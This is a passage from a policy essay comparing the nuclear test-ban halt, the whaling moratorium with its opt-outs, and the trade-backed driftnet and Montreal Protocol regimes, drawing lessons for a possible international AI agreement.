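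- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed only. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not even signed.

Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said this matched the American position and that Russia would not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal had little legal effect, since other missing ratifications already kept the treaty from entering into force and Russia remains a signatory. But it showed that a state can use an entry-into-force rule to justify withdrawing its ratification as well as withholding it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Russian officials blame the United States for the deadlock.

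Several nuclear powers insisted on the list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan or Israel stayed free to start. But the list also gave North Korea the same power over the treaty as the United States. A lower threshold, such as sixty ratifications from any states, would have brought the treaty into force many years ago. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice. The benefit of a lower threshold would have been limited, though, because the treaty allows short-notice inspections only on the territory of its parties. Inspectors could have visited Norway or Brazil, but not the former test sites in China, Russia or the United States until those countries ratified.

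### Ten tests in thirty years

Although the treaty has never taken effect, testing has almost stopped. The table treats explosions that a country set off together as one test.

| Country | Tests before the treaty opened for signature (September 1996) | Tests since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 0 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 0 |
| France | 210 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 0 |
| China | 45 | 0 |
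| India | 1 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 2,046 | 10 |

Nuclear testing fell from about 40 tests a year to one every three years. All ten known tests since 1996 were by states that had not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. This count leaves out the very small explosions that the United States accuses China and Russia of carrying out. India tested in May 1998, Pakistan followed within three weeks, and both then declared moratoria. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the five older nuclear powers responded by testing.

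The 1958 halt broke down after four tests by one outsider, but the later halt survived ten tests by three outsiders. One reason is that nobody could plausibly count an Indian or North Korean test as a gain for a rival superpower, as the Soviet Union had done with the French tests. The bigger reason is probably that military demand for testing had fallen. In 1961 the armed forces on both sides wanted new kinds of warhead. By the 1990s the Cold War was over, and the United States could maintain its existing weapons using data from more than a thousand past tests, along with computer simulations and laboratory experiments.

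A freeze also favours whichever country has tested most. *Experts* (Losey, Defense News, 2025) reported a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. By the same argument, China, with 45 tests, seems to have the most to gain from breaking the halt. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) mentions China's short test record as a possible motive for the alleged test.

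The current halt's age has probably also helped it last. Simon Cleobury argued in an RSIS paper that resuming tests would be much more politically damaging now than when the halt began, because states now treat restraint as an international norm. The first halt was too short to establish such a norm. It lasted less than three years, and for more than half of that time the United States openly reserved the right to end it.

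The second halt has not stopped countries from acquiring nuclear weapons or building more of them. North Korea became a nuclear power during it, and China has been expanding its arsenal with designs it tested before 1996 or developed without full tests.

### How the monitoring network detects a test

The treaty organisation, the CTBTO, has built most of its International Monitoring System without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In February 2026, 307 of a planned 337 facilities were operating, according to the CTBTO (2026). The full network consists of:

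- 170 seismic stations, which record shock waves in the ground;
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for explosions in the oceans;
- 60 infrasound stations, which pick up very low-frequency sound from explosions in the air;
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples.

An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. By comparing the two kinds of wave, analysts can usually tell whether an event was an explosion, but not whether it was nuclear. To confirm that, they need to detect radioactive material, which may take weeks to reach a station or never escape from the ground.

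Seismic stations detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in October 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. About two weeks after that test, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon from it. No station found xenon after the second test, in 2009. After the third, in 2013, a station in Japan detected the gas, but only 55 days later. These gaps did not matter much because North Korea announced its tests, but the network has not yet proved that a test took place when the country responsible denied it.

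Worldwide, the system can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. It can identify smaller ones at well-known test sites, where analysts have recordings of earlier explosions for comparison. Two specialists estimated in 2020 that such comparisons could lower the limit to a few tons, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty.

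Decoupling, however, makes a test look smaller by setting it off in an underground cavity. The largest reduction in apparent yield on record was a factor of 70, in a salt cavity. The US National Academy of Sciences expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, such as the rock at China's Lop Nur test site. A 400-ton test there could therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The tester would be taking a risk, because it could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

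How much a country could gain by cheating depends on the yield of the test. According to the Academy's 2012 study, which Liang summarised, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety checks and for simple low-yield weapons. With tests between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could improve its designs and prove that compact warheads work. Secret tests in the upper part of that range would be a serious breach of the treaty's purpose. A single test of a few tons would add much less to what China already knows.

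The five older nuclear powers agree that the treaty prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. But an experiment just above that threshold looks nearly the same from outside as a permitted one just below it. American officials faced this problem in December 1959, when they considered small experiments to check that warheads could not go off by accident. McCone opposed them because newspapers would report them as weapons tests, which would help Soviet propaganda as much as a real resumption of testing.

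### The American order and the accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the "Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Energy Department, not the military, is responsible for nuclear warhead tests. Some observers thought Trump was talking about missiles. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing to test.

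In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave a more specific justification for the order. He accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide its testing, and preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the treaty. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

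The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The monitoring network recorded two tiny seismic events near Lop Nur that day, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tons. The CTBTO could not determine their cause from these data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a wave pattern that fits an explosion, but the finding relied on one good station and the pattern could also come from an earthquake. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day, though a country that decoupled a test would presumably also have hidden the work on the surface. American officials may have unpublished intelligence. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the treaty organisation's access to seismic sensors on Chinese territory.

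The phrase "on an equal basis" works like a matching clause that one government wrote for itself, without the duty to consult that the naval treaties of the 1930s imposed. A full-scale test would be far out of proportion to an alleged explosion of 10 tons. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, argued in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that an American test would probably set off a chain of tests by other countries, even if the accusation against China is true.

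By early December 2026, thirteen months after the order, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. The experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, the method China is alleged to have used, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

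In May, Britain, France and the United States proposed that the five powers discuss ways to detect tests of any size. American officials told reporters in September that they had been quietly discussing the 2020 event with China. CNN then reported that the two governments had considered visits to each other's nuclear sites, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Voluntary visits would be the most promising substitute for the missing inspections, since no country would have to ratify them.

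American officials have meanwhile attacked the halt itself. The US mission, announcing an event at the United Nations on 8 October, called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". At the event, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, repeated the charge against China and an older, disputed charge that Russia had tested in secret. If both charges are true, two of the halt's five main members have secretly violated it. The halt would still have prevented large tests, which matter most for new weapons, but the United States would have been following a stricter rule than its rivals.

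On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kimball was unimpressed, noting in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that a formal nuclear dialogue between those three countries, Britain and France has produced no tangible results on arms control since it began in 2010.

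## Commercial whaling since 1982: legal opt-outs inside the regime

The test-ban treaty gave each of 44 states a veto over its entry into force. Under the whaling treaty of 1946, members can change the rules by a three-fourths vote, so no single country can block a decision, but any country can exempt itself from a change it dislikes. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which administers the treaty, voted to halt commercial whaling worldwide. The halt took effect in the 1985/86 season and is still in force. Since then whalers have killed almost 50,000 whales for sale or under research permits, mostly in ways the treaty allows.

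### Zero catch limits and three ways out

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The International Whaling Commission regulates hunting through the Schedule, a binding annex that sets catch limits for each stock. In 1982 it added paragraph 10(e), which set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season for factory ships on the open sea and the 1986 season for coastal whaling. This gave whalers more than three years to wind down. The paragraph also called for a review by 1990, so the halt was meant to be temporary.

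A government that wanted to carry on had three legal options:

- It could object within 90 days of being notified, under Article V.
- It could issue permits under Article VIII to kill whales for scientific research. The government itself decides how many whales to allow, the permits override the rest of the treaty, and the meat can be sold.
- It could leave the treaty, which takes about six months.

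Indigenous communities in places such as Greenland and Alaska have separate quotas for subsistence hunting, which the moratorium does not affect.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru dropped its objection in 1983. The Soviet Union never did, and its fleet killed 3,028 minke whales, a relatively small species, in each of the first two Antarctic seasons under the moratorium. It then stopped, although the objection left the Soviet Union, and later Russia, free to hunt. The International Whaling Commission's official record, *Total catches*, lists no commercial catch by either after that.

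Objections also complicated the rules for particular stocks. When the International Whaling Commission entered the new zero catch limits in its tables, it left one limit for North Pacific sperm whales unchanged because of an existing objection to a footnote, according to its *Amendments to the Schedule* (1985).

### Norway keeps its objection

Besides objecting to the moratorium, Norway also had to object in 1985 when the Commission classified the minke whales of the northeast Atlantic as a protected stock (International Whaling Commission, 1998). Its whalers had killed about 2,000 minkes a year in the decade before the moratorium, but they killed 379 in 1986 and 373 in 1987. Norway then ended the commercial hunt because the United States was threatening sanctions on its seafood, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a briefing by five campaign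 groups.

An objection does not lapse if a country stops using it. Norway killed 289 whales under scientific permits between 1988 and 1994. In 1993 it resumed commercial whaling under the objection it had made in 1982, and its commercial catch rose from 157 whales that year to a peak of 736 in 2014.

The International Whaling Commission could do little except complain. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), it noted that it had called on Norway in each of the previous three years to stop whaling, and that Norway had raised its quota again.

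Norway has used the Commission's own method for calculating safe catches, but with looser settings. The method includes a "tuning level", roughly the share of a stock's original size to be preserved in the long run. The Commission chose 0.72. Norway started at that level, lowered it to 0.66 in 2003 and reached 0.60 in 2005, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. An objecting country can therefore use the Commission's method and still decide how cautious to be.

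### Japan uses all three exits

Japan killed 2,769 whales under its objection in 1986, counting the Antarctic season that began that year. The United States could respond under two laws, both of which applied once the secretary of commerce certified that a country's citizens were undermining an international conservation agreement. The Pelly Amendment allowed, but did not require, the president to restrict imports of the country's fish products. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, which dealt specifically with whaling, required the government to cut the country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half.

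Japan valued those fishing grounds and agreed to withdraw its objection, so the moratorium became binding on it from 1987. Japan immediately began whaling under scientific permits instead. Its first Antarctic hunt under these permits, in 1987/88, killed 273 minke whales, compared with 1,941 the season before. American pressure had therefore reduced Japan's Antarctic catch by 86%, even though the exemption for scientific whaling remained open.

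The permit hunt then grew. By 2005, counting the Antarctic season that began that year, Japan was killing 1,243 whales a year. A company formed from the assets of Japan's largest whaling firms did much of the hunting. Critics in the Commission said the hunt was commercial and the research was not needed to manage whale stocks.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. In 2014 the court ruled that Japan's second Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research", because its aims did not justify killing so many whales. The judgment applied only to that programme, not to research permits in general. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season, then began a new programme that killed about 334 a season. That was fewer than the earlier programme's average of 435 over its nine seasons, but more than its average of 260 over the last five.

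In 2016 the Commission declared that future research permits would need its approval, but it had no power to enforce this (The Maritime Executive, *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits*). An AI pause that exempted research would have the same problem if each government decided for itself what counted as research.

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, had more effect on sei whales than the whaling convention did. In 2018 a CITES committee ruled that Japan was violating CITES by landing sei whale meat from the high seas for mainly commercial purposes. Japan then limited its sei hunt to its own waters, and the yearly catch fell from 134 to 25.

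Also in 2018, the Commission rejected another Japanese attempt to lift the moratorium, and Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019. It had first objected to the moratorium, then been bound by it while whaling under an exemption. But it killed fewer whales after leaving, 307 in 2020 compared with 640 in 2018. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic and restricted its commercial hunt to its own waters.

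### Iceland leaves and comes back with a reservation

Iceland did not object in time, so the moratorium bound it from the start. Iceland killed 362 whales under scientific permits from 1986 to 1989, sold most of the products to Japan, and left the Commission in 1992.

In 2002 Iceland tried to return with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), the moratorium, which would give it the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. Members voted 25 to 20 that May to uphold an earlier refusal, as Just Food reported. At a special meeting later that year, they voted 19 to 18 that Iceland was a member, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002). Several governments still regard the reservation as contrary to international law.

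If Iceland's reservation is valid, the 90-day deadline for objections has little force, because a member that misses it can leave and rejoin with a reservation. Yet Iceland did not hunt whales while it was outside the commission, and the official list shows no Icelandic catch between 1990 and 2002. It resumed scientific whaling in 2003 and commercial whaling in 2006, after rejoining. Iceland apparently valued legal cover, or access to buyers abroad, more than formal freedom from the rule.

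### How many whales, and by which route

The Commission's list gives these totals from the 1985/86 season to 2022, leaving out subsistence hunts and catches that the Commission treats as illegal.

| Route | Countries | Whales killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway 16,127; Soviet Union 6,056; Japan 5,519 | 27,702 | 57% |
| Scientific permit | Japan 17,637; Iceland 562; Norway 289; South Korea 69 | 18,557 | 38% |
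| Reservation | Iceland | 1,454 | 3% |
| Hunting after withdrawal | Japan | 1,136 | 2% |
| Total | | 48,849 | 100% |

Whalers killed 6,361 whales in 1986, 348 in 1988 and 288 in 1991. As Norway resumed commercial hunting and Japan expanded its permits, the catch rose to 1,921 in 2005. It was 999 in 2022 and 825 in 2023, when Norway took 507, Japan 294 and Iceland 24.

Campaign groups give a lower total than the official list. The Environmental Investigation Agency and its partners counted more than 44,000 whales killed up to August 2024, but only by Japan, Norway and Iceland. Most of the difference is the Soviet catch. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2010) includes that catch, and its figure for 1986 matches the official one exactly. For 2023, official data in Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight* show 1,213 whales killed, 369 of them in subsistence hunts. The remaining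 844 are 19 more than the campaigners' figures for the three whaling countries, probably because of illegal catches elsewhere.

The campaigners rely largely on what the whaling governments report, so both sets of figures could be wrong in the same way even though they agree closely.

### Who checks the catch

Earlier catch reports had been badly wrong. From the late 1940s to the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales that they did not report, many of them from protected species. The Soviet Union was a member of the International Whaling Commission throughout and was secretly breaking its rules. Other governments learned the extent of the violations only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists released the true records. A scheme that began in 1972 put foreign observers on factory ships, which made large-scale falsification much harder.

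No comparable scheme covers commercial whaling today. In 1994 the Commission endorsed a formula for setting catch limits if it ever lifted the moratorium, but its members also wanted a system of inspection and observation first. They negotiated for more than a decade and gave up in 2007. As a result, the temporary halt stayed in place indefinitely, and the hunts that continued remained under national supervision.

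Norway and Japan keep DNA registers of the whales their fleets land. An inspector can compare meat on sale with the register, and meat with no match may come from an illegal catch. This works only if the registers are complete and someone tests the meat, and the Environmental Investigation Agency reports problems with the registers. Norwegian boats also had to carry a "blue box", an electronic device that recorded their activity. The agency notes that Norway dropped this requirement in 2023 and concludes that nobody now monitors the hunt. That is probably an overstatement if the DNA register still operates, but monitoring at sea has become weaker.

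Japan has left the Commission but still reports its catches. It gives the data to NAMMCO, a smaller body founded by North Atlantic whaling countries, and NAMMCO (2026) has published Japan's figures for 2024. The Fisheries Agency of Japan says that it calculates its catch limits by the Commission's method and that it notified the Commission's scientists before adding fin whales to the hunt in July 2024. The campaign groups dispute that it gave notice, saying that Japan did not tell the scientists about the plan when they met that May. Japan caught 30 fin whales that year. Because it is no longer a member, Japan can decide what to share and when, which is a loss for the Commission's members even if the figures are accurate.

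### What recovered

Humpbacks are the clearest success. About 50,000 were migrating to feeding grounds in Antarctica in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the Commission had banned the hunting of humpback and blue whales in 1966, twenty years before the moratorium took effect, so the earlier ban probably explains most of the recovery. No country has reported killing a blue whale since the moratorium began, apart from a few hybrids of blue and fin whales.

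Fin whales gained protection in the Southern Hemisphere in 1976. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes the species as vulnerable, and both Iceland and Japan hunt it. Minke whales were the main commercial catch by the 1980s, so the moratorium affected them most directly. Surveys have found a significant decline in minkes in Icelandic waters, but many may have moved, since the distribution of several whale species there has changed.

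The campaign groups credit the moratorium, together with the CITES trade bans, with saving the hunted species from extinction. That seems too generous to the moratorium, since the most depleted species were already protected. It probably helped most by keeping whalers from exhausting one species and moving on to the next, as they had done before. Climate change, fishing nets and ship collisions also affect whale numbers, so nobody can measure the moratorium's effect from population counts alone.

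### Whether the objection clause helped

The main whaling countries had exempted themselves by objecting, and objectors accounted for 97% of the whales killed in 1986. There is a good case that the opt-out clause removed most of the moratorium's effect at the start. A rule that binds only countries with little wish to break it easily passes the compliance test but may achieve nothing.

The opposite reading is that there would have been no moratorium without the clause. Whaling countries helped write the treaty in 1946, and they probably would not have accepted majority decisions about their own industry without a right to opt out. If the Commission had needed consensus, any of the four objectors could have blocked the 1982 decision, as India blocked the test-ban text in 1996. The clause also let Norway stay in the Commission, where it still reports its catch and other members can question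 it every two years.

The second reading is more convincing on how the moratorium came about but less convincing on reporting, since Japan has continued to report after leaving the IWC. Japan's history also suggests that the opt-outs affected how many whales were killed, though the second reading can make them sound harmless. Each time Japan lost one way to continue whaling, it found another, but with a much smaller fleet. It killed 2,769 whales in 1986 under its objection, averaged about 550 a year under scientific permits, and has taken about 290 a year since it left.

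The United States, not the treaty, brought about the first of those reductions by threatening Japan's access to fish. Trade pressure later worked on driftnet fleets too. The objection clause made the moratorium possible, and outside pressure then limited how much the objecting countries used it.

### Falling demand

Another, simpler explanation for the small catches of recent years is that few people want to eat whale. Norway's whalers killed 507 minkes in 2023 out of a quota of 1,000, and never used more than 67% of their quota in the decade to 2023. The number of Norwegian whaling boats fell from 31 in 2005 to nine in 2023. In a 2022 poll, 2% of Norwegians said they often ate whale meat. Japan had more than 4,300 tonnes of unsold meat in freezers before the 2024 season. The quotas also no longer seem to limit catches much. Inside Climate News' *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure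 to End Commercial Whaling* puts Norway's 2026 quota at 1,641, more than three times its 2023 catch.

Most of these figures come from groups that want whaling to end, but Norway's unused quotas are hard to explain except by weak demand, because its objection to the moratorium lets it hunt as many whales as it likes.

Demand cannot explain the early decline, though, because the worldwide catch fell by 95% between 1986 and 1988, far faster than people change what they eat. About half of that drop came from the Soviet decision to stop whaling, and most of the rest came from Japan and Norway giving up commercial whaling under American pressure. Demand also depends partly on the moratorium. The CITES bans on trade in whale products followed the Commission's protection of each species and closed most foreign markets, although Japan, Norway and Iceland opted out of several bans and still trade with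 one another.

On balance, the moratorium and American pressure explain the collapse of whaling in the late 1980s, and weak demand explains why the opt-outs have done so little damage since. Governments have supported whaling to some extent despite weak demand. In some years Norway's subsidies were worth at least half the value of the whale meat landed, and in 2024 a Japanese company launched a factory ship costing 7.5 billion yen (about $47 million) with help from state loans. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2025) attributes this persistence to national symbolism. If so, foreign pressure may have helped keep the last small hunts going. An opt-out clause in an AI agreement would be much more dangerous, because objectors would be exempt from a halt in a growing industry.

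### Hobart and the Icelandic bill

The three-fourths rule made the moratorium hard to adopt and also makes it hard to lift. In 2006 whaling countries and their allies passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in place because a simple majority cannot amend the Schedule.

Pro-whaling states tried again at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, which began on 27 September 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, backed by Palau, Togo and two other Caribbean states, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Its supporters withdrew it on the last day (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). *IWC70*, by the campaign group OceanCare, attributes the withdrawal to strong opposition from other members.

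Iceland may now give up whaling voluntarily. Its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 and is considering a permanent ban in particular, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). In 2023, 51% of Icelanders opposed whaling, up from 18% ten years earlier. The hunt continued in 2026, and a campaign group counted 80 fin whales killed by 9 September, out of a quota of 150. If parliament passes a ban, Norway will be the only member of the Commission that still hunts whales commercially.

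## Driftnets and ozone-depleting chemicals: trade measures that brought holdouts in

American threats against fish exports did more to reduce whaling in the 1980s than the whaling treaty did. Two other international efforts of that period relied on trade pressure much more openly. The United Nations called for a halt to large-scale driftnet fishing but could not enforce it, so the United States threatened to ban fish imports from countries that continued. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, itself included a trade ban against countries that did not join.

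### Forty kilometres of net

A driftnet hangs from floats like a curtain, drifts with the current and entangles whatever swims into it. A large vessel commonly set up to 40 km of net (Huppert and Mittleman, 1993, *Economic Effects of the United Nations Moratorium on High Seas Driftnet Fishing*). Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese crews used these nets to catch squid, tuna and billfish, but the nets also killed marine mammals, turtles and seabirds.

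The three fleets had a lot to lose. In 1990 they took about 319,000 tonnes of squid from the North Pacific, nearly 18% of the world's squid catch. In 1991 they employed more than 16,000 crew and landed fish worth about $785 million.

In December 1989 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium by mid-1992, but said it need not apply if "statistically sound analysis" supported measures to protect marine life. The governments of Japan, Korea and Taiwan thought they could save the fishery by supplying data. NOAA Fisheries' *High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries of Japan, Korea and Taiwan* describes the joint programmes they took part in, which put scientific observers on board. But their opponents wanted proof that the nets did no harm, which was extremely difficult to provide.

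A second resolution, 46/215, removed the exception. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution on Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1992) records that the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 20 December 1991. It called on countries to halve their driftnet fishing by June 1992 and stop by the end of that year. Yeong Gong, who directed South Korea's fisheries research institute, complained to Huppert and Mittleman that the countries behind the ban did not apply the same standard of proof to their own fisheries.

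General Assembly resolutions do not bind UN members, as Salem Press' *Great Events from History* points out, and Taiwan was not a member. All three fleets still left the North Pacific by the end of December 1992. The table shows how many vessels held licences or fished there, what each government offered owners, and how much of the 1991 fleet Huppert and Mittleman expected owners to scrap.

| Fleet | 1988 | 1991 | 1992 | Top payment per vessel | Expected scrapping |
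|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 463 | 454 | 426 | About $1 million | 83% |
| South Korea | 140 | 142 | 139 | About $50,000 | 21% |
| Taiwan | 179 | 110 | 64 | $200,000 | 27% |
| Total | 782 | 706 | 629 | | |

Taiwan's scrapping figure also covers 113 vessels in the Indian Ocean. The 1992 total overstates how much fishing went on, because South Korea had already converted 34 of its vessels to other uses.

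Where payments were low, owners planned to keep fishing with other methods. About 90 South Korean vessels were expected to switch to squid jigging, which uses lines instead of nets, and about 90 Taiwanese vessels to tuna longlining. The resolution did not target squid fishing itself, so the switch to jigging is more a success than leakage. Longlining is a worse substitute because its hooks also catch turtles and seabirds.

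### The American threat

Washington could already threaten sanctions before the second resolution. A 1990 law, described in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016), extended the Pelly Amendment, one of the sanctions laws behind the whaling threats, to countries whose driftnet fishing undermined an international agreement. The High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act of November 1992 made the procedure stricter:

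1. The secretary of commerce identifies a country whose vessels or citizens use large driftnets on the high seas. The United States then closes its ports to that country's driftnet vessels.
2. Within 30 days, the president must open talks with the country to end the fishing.
3. If the talks are not "satisfactorily concluded" within 90 days, the president must ban imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment.
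4. If the fishing continues for six months, or the country retaliates, the president may extend the embargo to other products.

The three governments had agreed to stop before the 1992 law passed, so it cannot explain their decision. It probably mattered more in keeping them from resuming. The earlier threats are a better explanation. Huppert and Mittleman listed the risk of sanctions among the reasons the fleets shrank after 1988, along with ageing vessels and crews and high wages in Japan. Taiwan provides the clearest evidence. It started buying back vessels in July 1990, well before the others, and one of its fisheries officials explained that because Taiwan was outside the UN, "there was more pressure from the U.S."

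### Italy in the American courts

The threat was less automatic than the law made it look. Italian boats were still using long driftnets in the Mediterranean, but the secretary of commerce did not identify Italy, an American ally, under the law. Animal protection groups sued in 1995, and the Court of International Trade ruled that the secretary had broken the law, according to the Federal Circuit's 2001 appeal judgment, *Humane Society of the United States v. Clinton*.

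The secretary identified Italy in March 1996. Italy agreed in July to end the fishing, and in January 1997 the secretary certified that it had done so. But Italy's own data for 1997 showed 59 violations and the seizure of 98.5 km of net. The groups sued again, and in 1999 the court ordered the secretary to identify Italy a second time. The court refused to order an import ban, ruling that the president had discretion to decide whether talks had ended satisfactorily. The appeal court agreed in January 2001.

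American courts could therefore make the US government admit that Italy was breaking the rule, but they could not make it impose the penalty. A country in Taiwan's position had more reason to fear the law than Italy did. The European Union later adopted a ban on driftnets for tuna and swordfish, effective from 2002, that bound Italian crews.

### What the patrols find

Ships and aircraft from several countries look for illegal driftnets in the North Pacific. Their sightings rose from two in 2000 to 98 in 2006, then fell to a total of 11 from 2009 to 2016. The National Marine Fisheries Service could not tell whether illegal fishing had increased in 2006 or whether patrols had discovered an existing autumn fishery. The counts may also include the same vessel more than once. Still, American crews identified 1,260 fishing vessels obeying the rules in 2016, and the evidence against the two suspicious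 vessels that year was weak. One had its net in Russian waters, where the moratorium did not apply, and the other had no net in the water.

We can learn little from these numbers about the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean, where there were fewer patrols. National Fisherman's *Shark finning, endangered species found in high seas boardings* reports that the North Pacific operation set up to enforce the moratorium now looks for every kind of illegal fishing.

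The United States has also extended the port penalty to other offences, with mixed results. It has barred some Mexican vessels from its ports since February 2022 for fishing illegally in American waters, according to NOAA's *Improving International Fisheries Management* (2023). But NOAA Fisheries' *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch* listed Mexico again in 2026. A port ban puts little pressure on small boats that never planned to land their fish in an American port.

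### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol first required a 50% cut in the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

A phase-out is just as exposed to leakage as a moratorium. CFC factories could move to countries outside the treaty and sell CFCs, or refrigerators containing them, back to members. Article 4 was meant to prevent this. The 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members also had to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those. They had to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such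 as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but later decided this was not feasible.

The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members through the way it calculated consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. The 1987 text, reprinted in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), stopped members from subtracting exports to non-members after 1992. CFCs that a company sold to a non-member would then count toward its own country's consumption limit. Amendments later banned such exports outright.

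Two further rules made the ban fairer and harder to escape. A non-party that met the treaty's limits and reported its data could keep trading, and in a decision listed by UNEP under *Decision IV/17C*, the members applied this exemption to Colombia. Under the current treaty text published by UNEP, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical also counts as a non-party for that chemical. A country that declined a new ozone rule would therefore lose the right to trade that chemical with members that accepted the rule, whereas Norway faced no penalty within the whaling treaty for objecting to the whaling moratorium.

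### How a trade ban changes a holdout's choice

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argued that the trade ban made each country's best choice depend on how many others had joined, whereas without it each did best by staying out whatever the others did.

In a hypothetical example, ten identical countries trade with one another. Phasing out CFCs costs each country $4 million a year, net of its own benefit, and benefits each of the other nine by $1 million. If all ten join the phase-out, each gains $9 million from the others and loses $4 million on its own, so each is $5 million better off than if nobody joins. But any single country saves $4 million by staying out, so nobody joins.

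Now suppose that members ban trade with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner costs both sides $1 million a year. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, then:

- joining costs 4 + (9 − *k*), because the new member gives up trade with the remaining outsiders;
- staying out costs *k*, because the outsider loses its trade with the members.

The benefit from other countries' phase-outs is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison.

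| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining ($ million) | Cost of staying out ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Stay out |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | Stay out |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Join |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | Join |

Once seven other countries have joined, a holdout does better by joining, and its joining makes membership more attractive to the next holdout. Barrett called this tipping. But when few countries have joined, the ban hurts members more than nonmembers, and the treaty never attracts enough countries to succeed.

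An entry-into-force rule can solve that problem. If the treaty in this example binds nobody until eight countries have ratified it, no country risks ending up in a small club with few trading partners. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, and it met that condition in time to take effect on 1 January 1989. The rule gave no small country a veto, unlike the test-ban treaty's list of 44 states.

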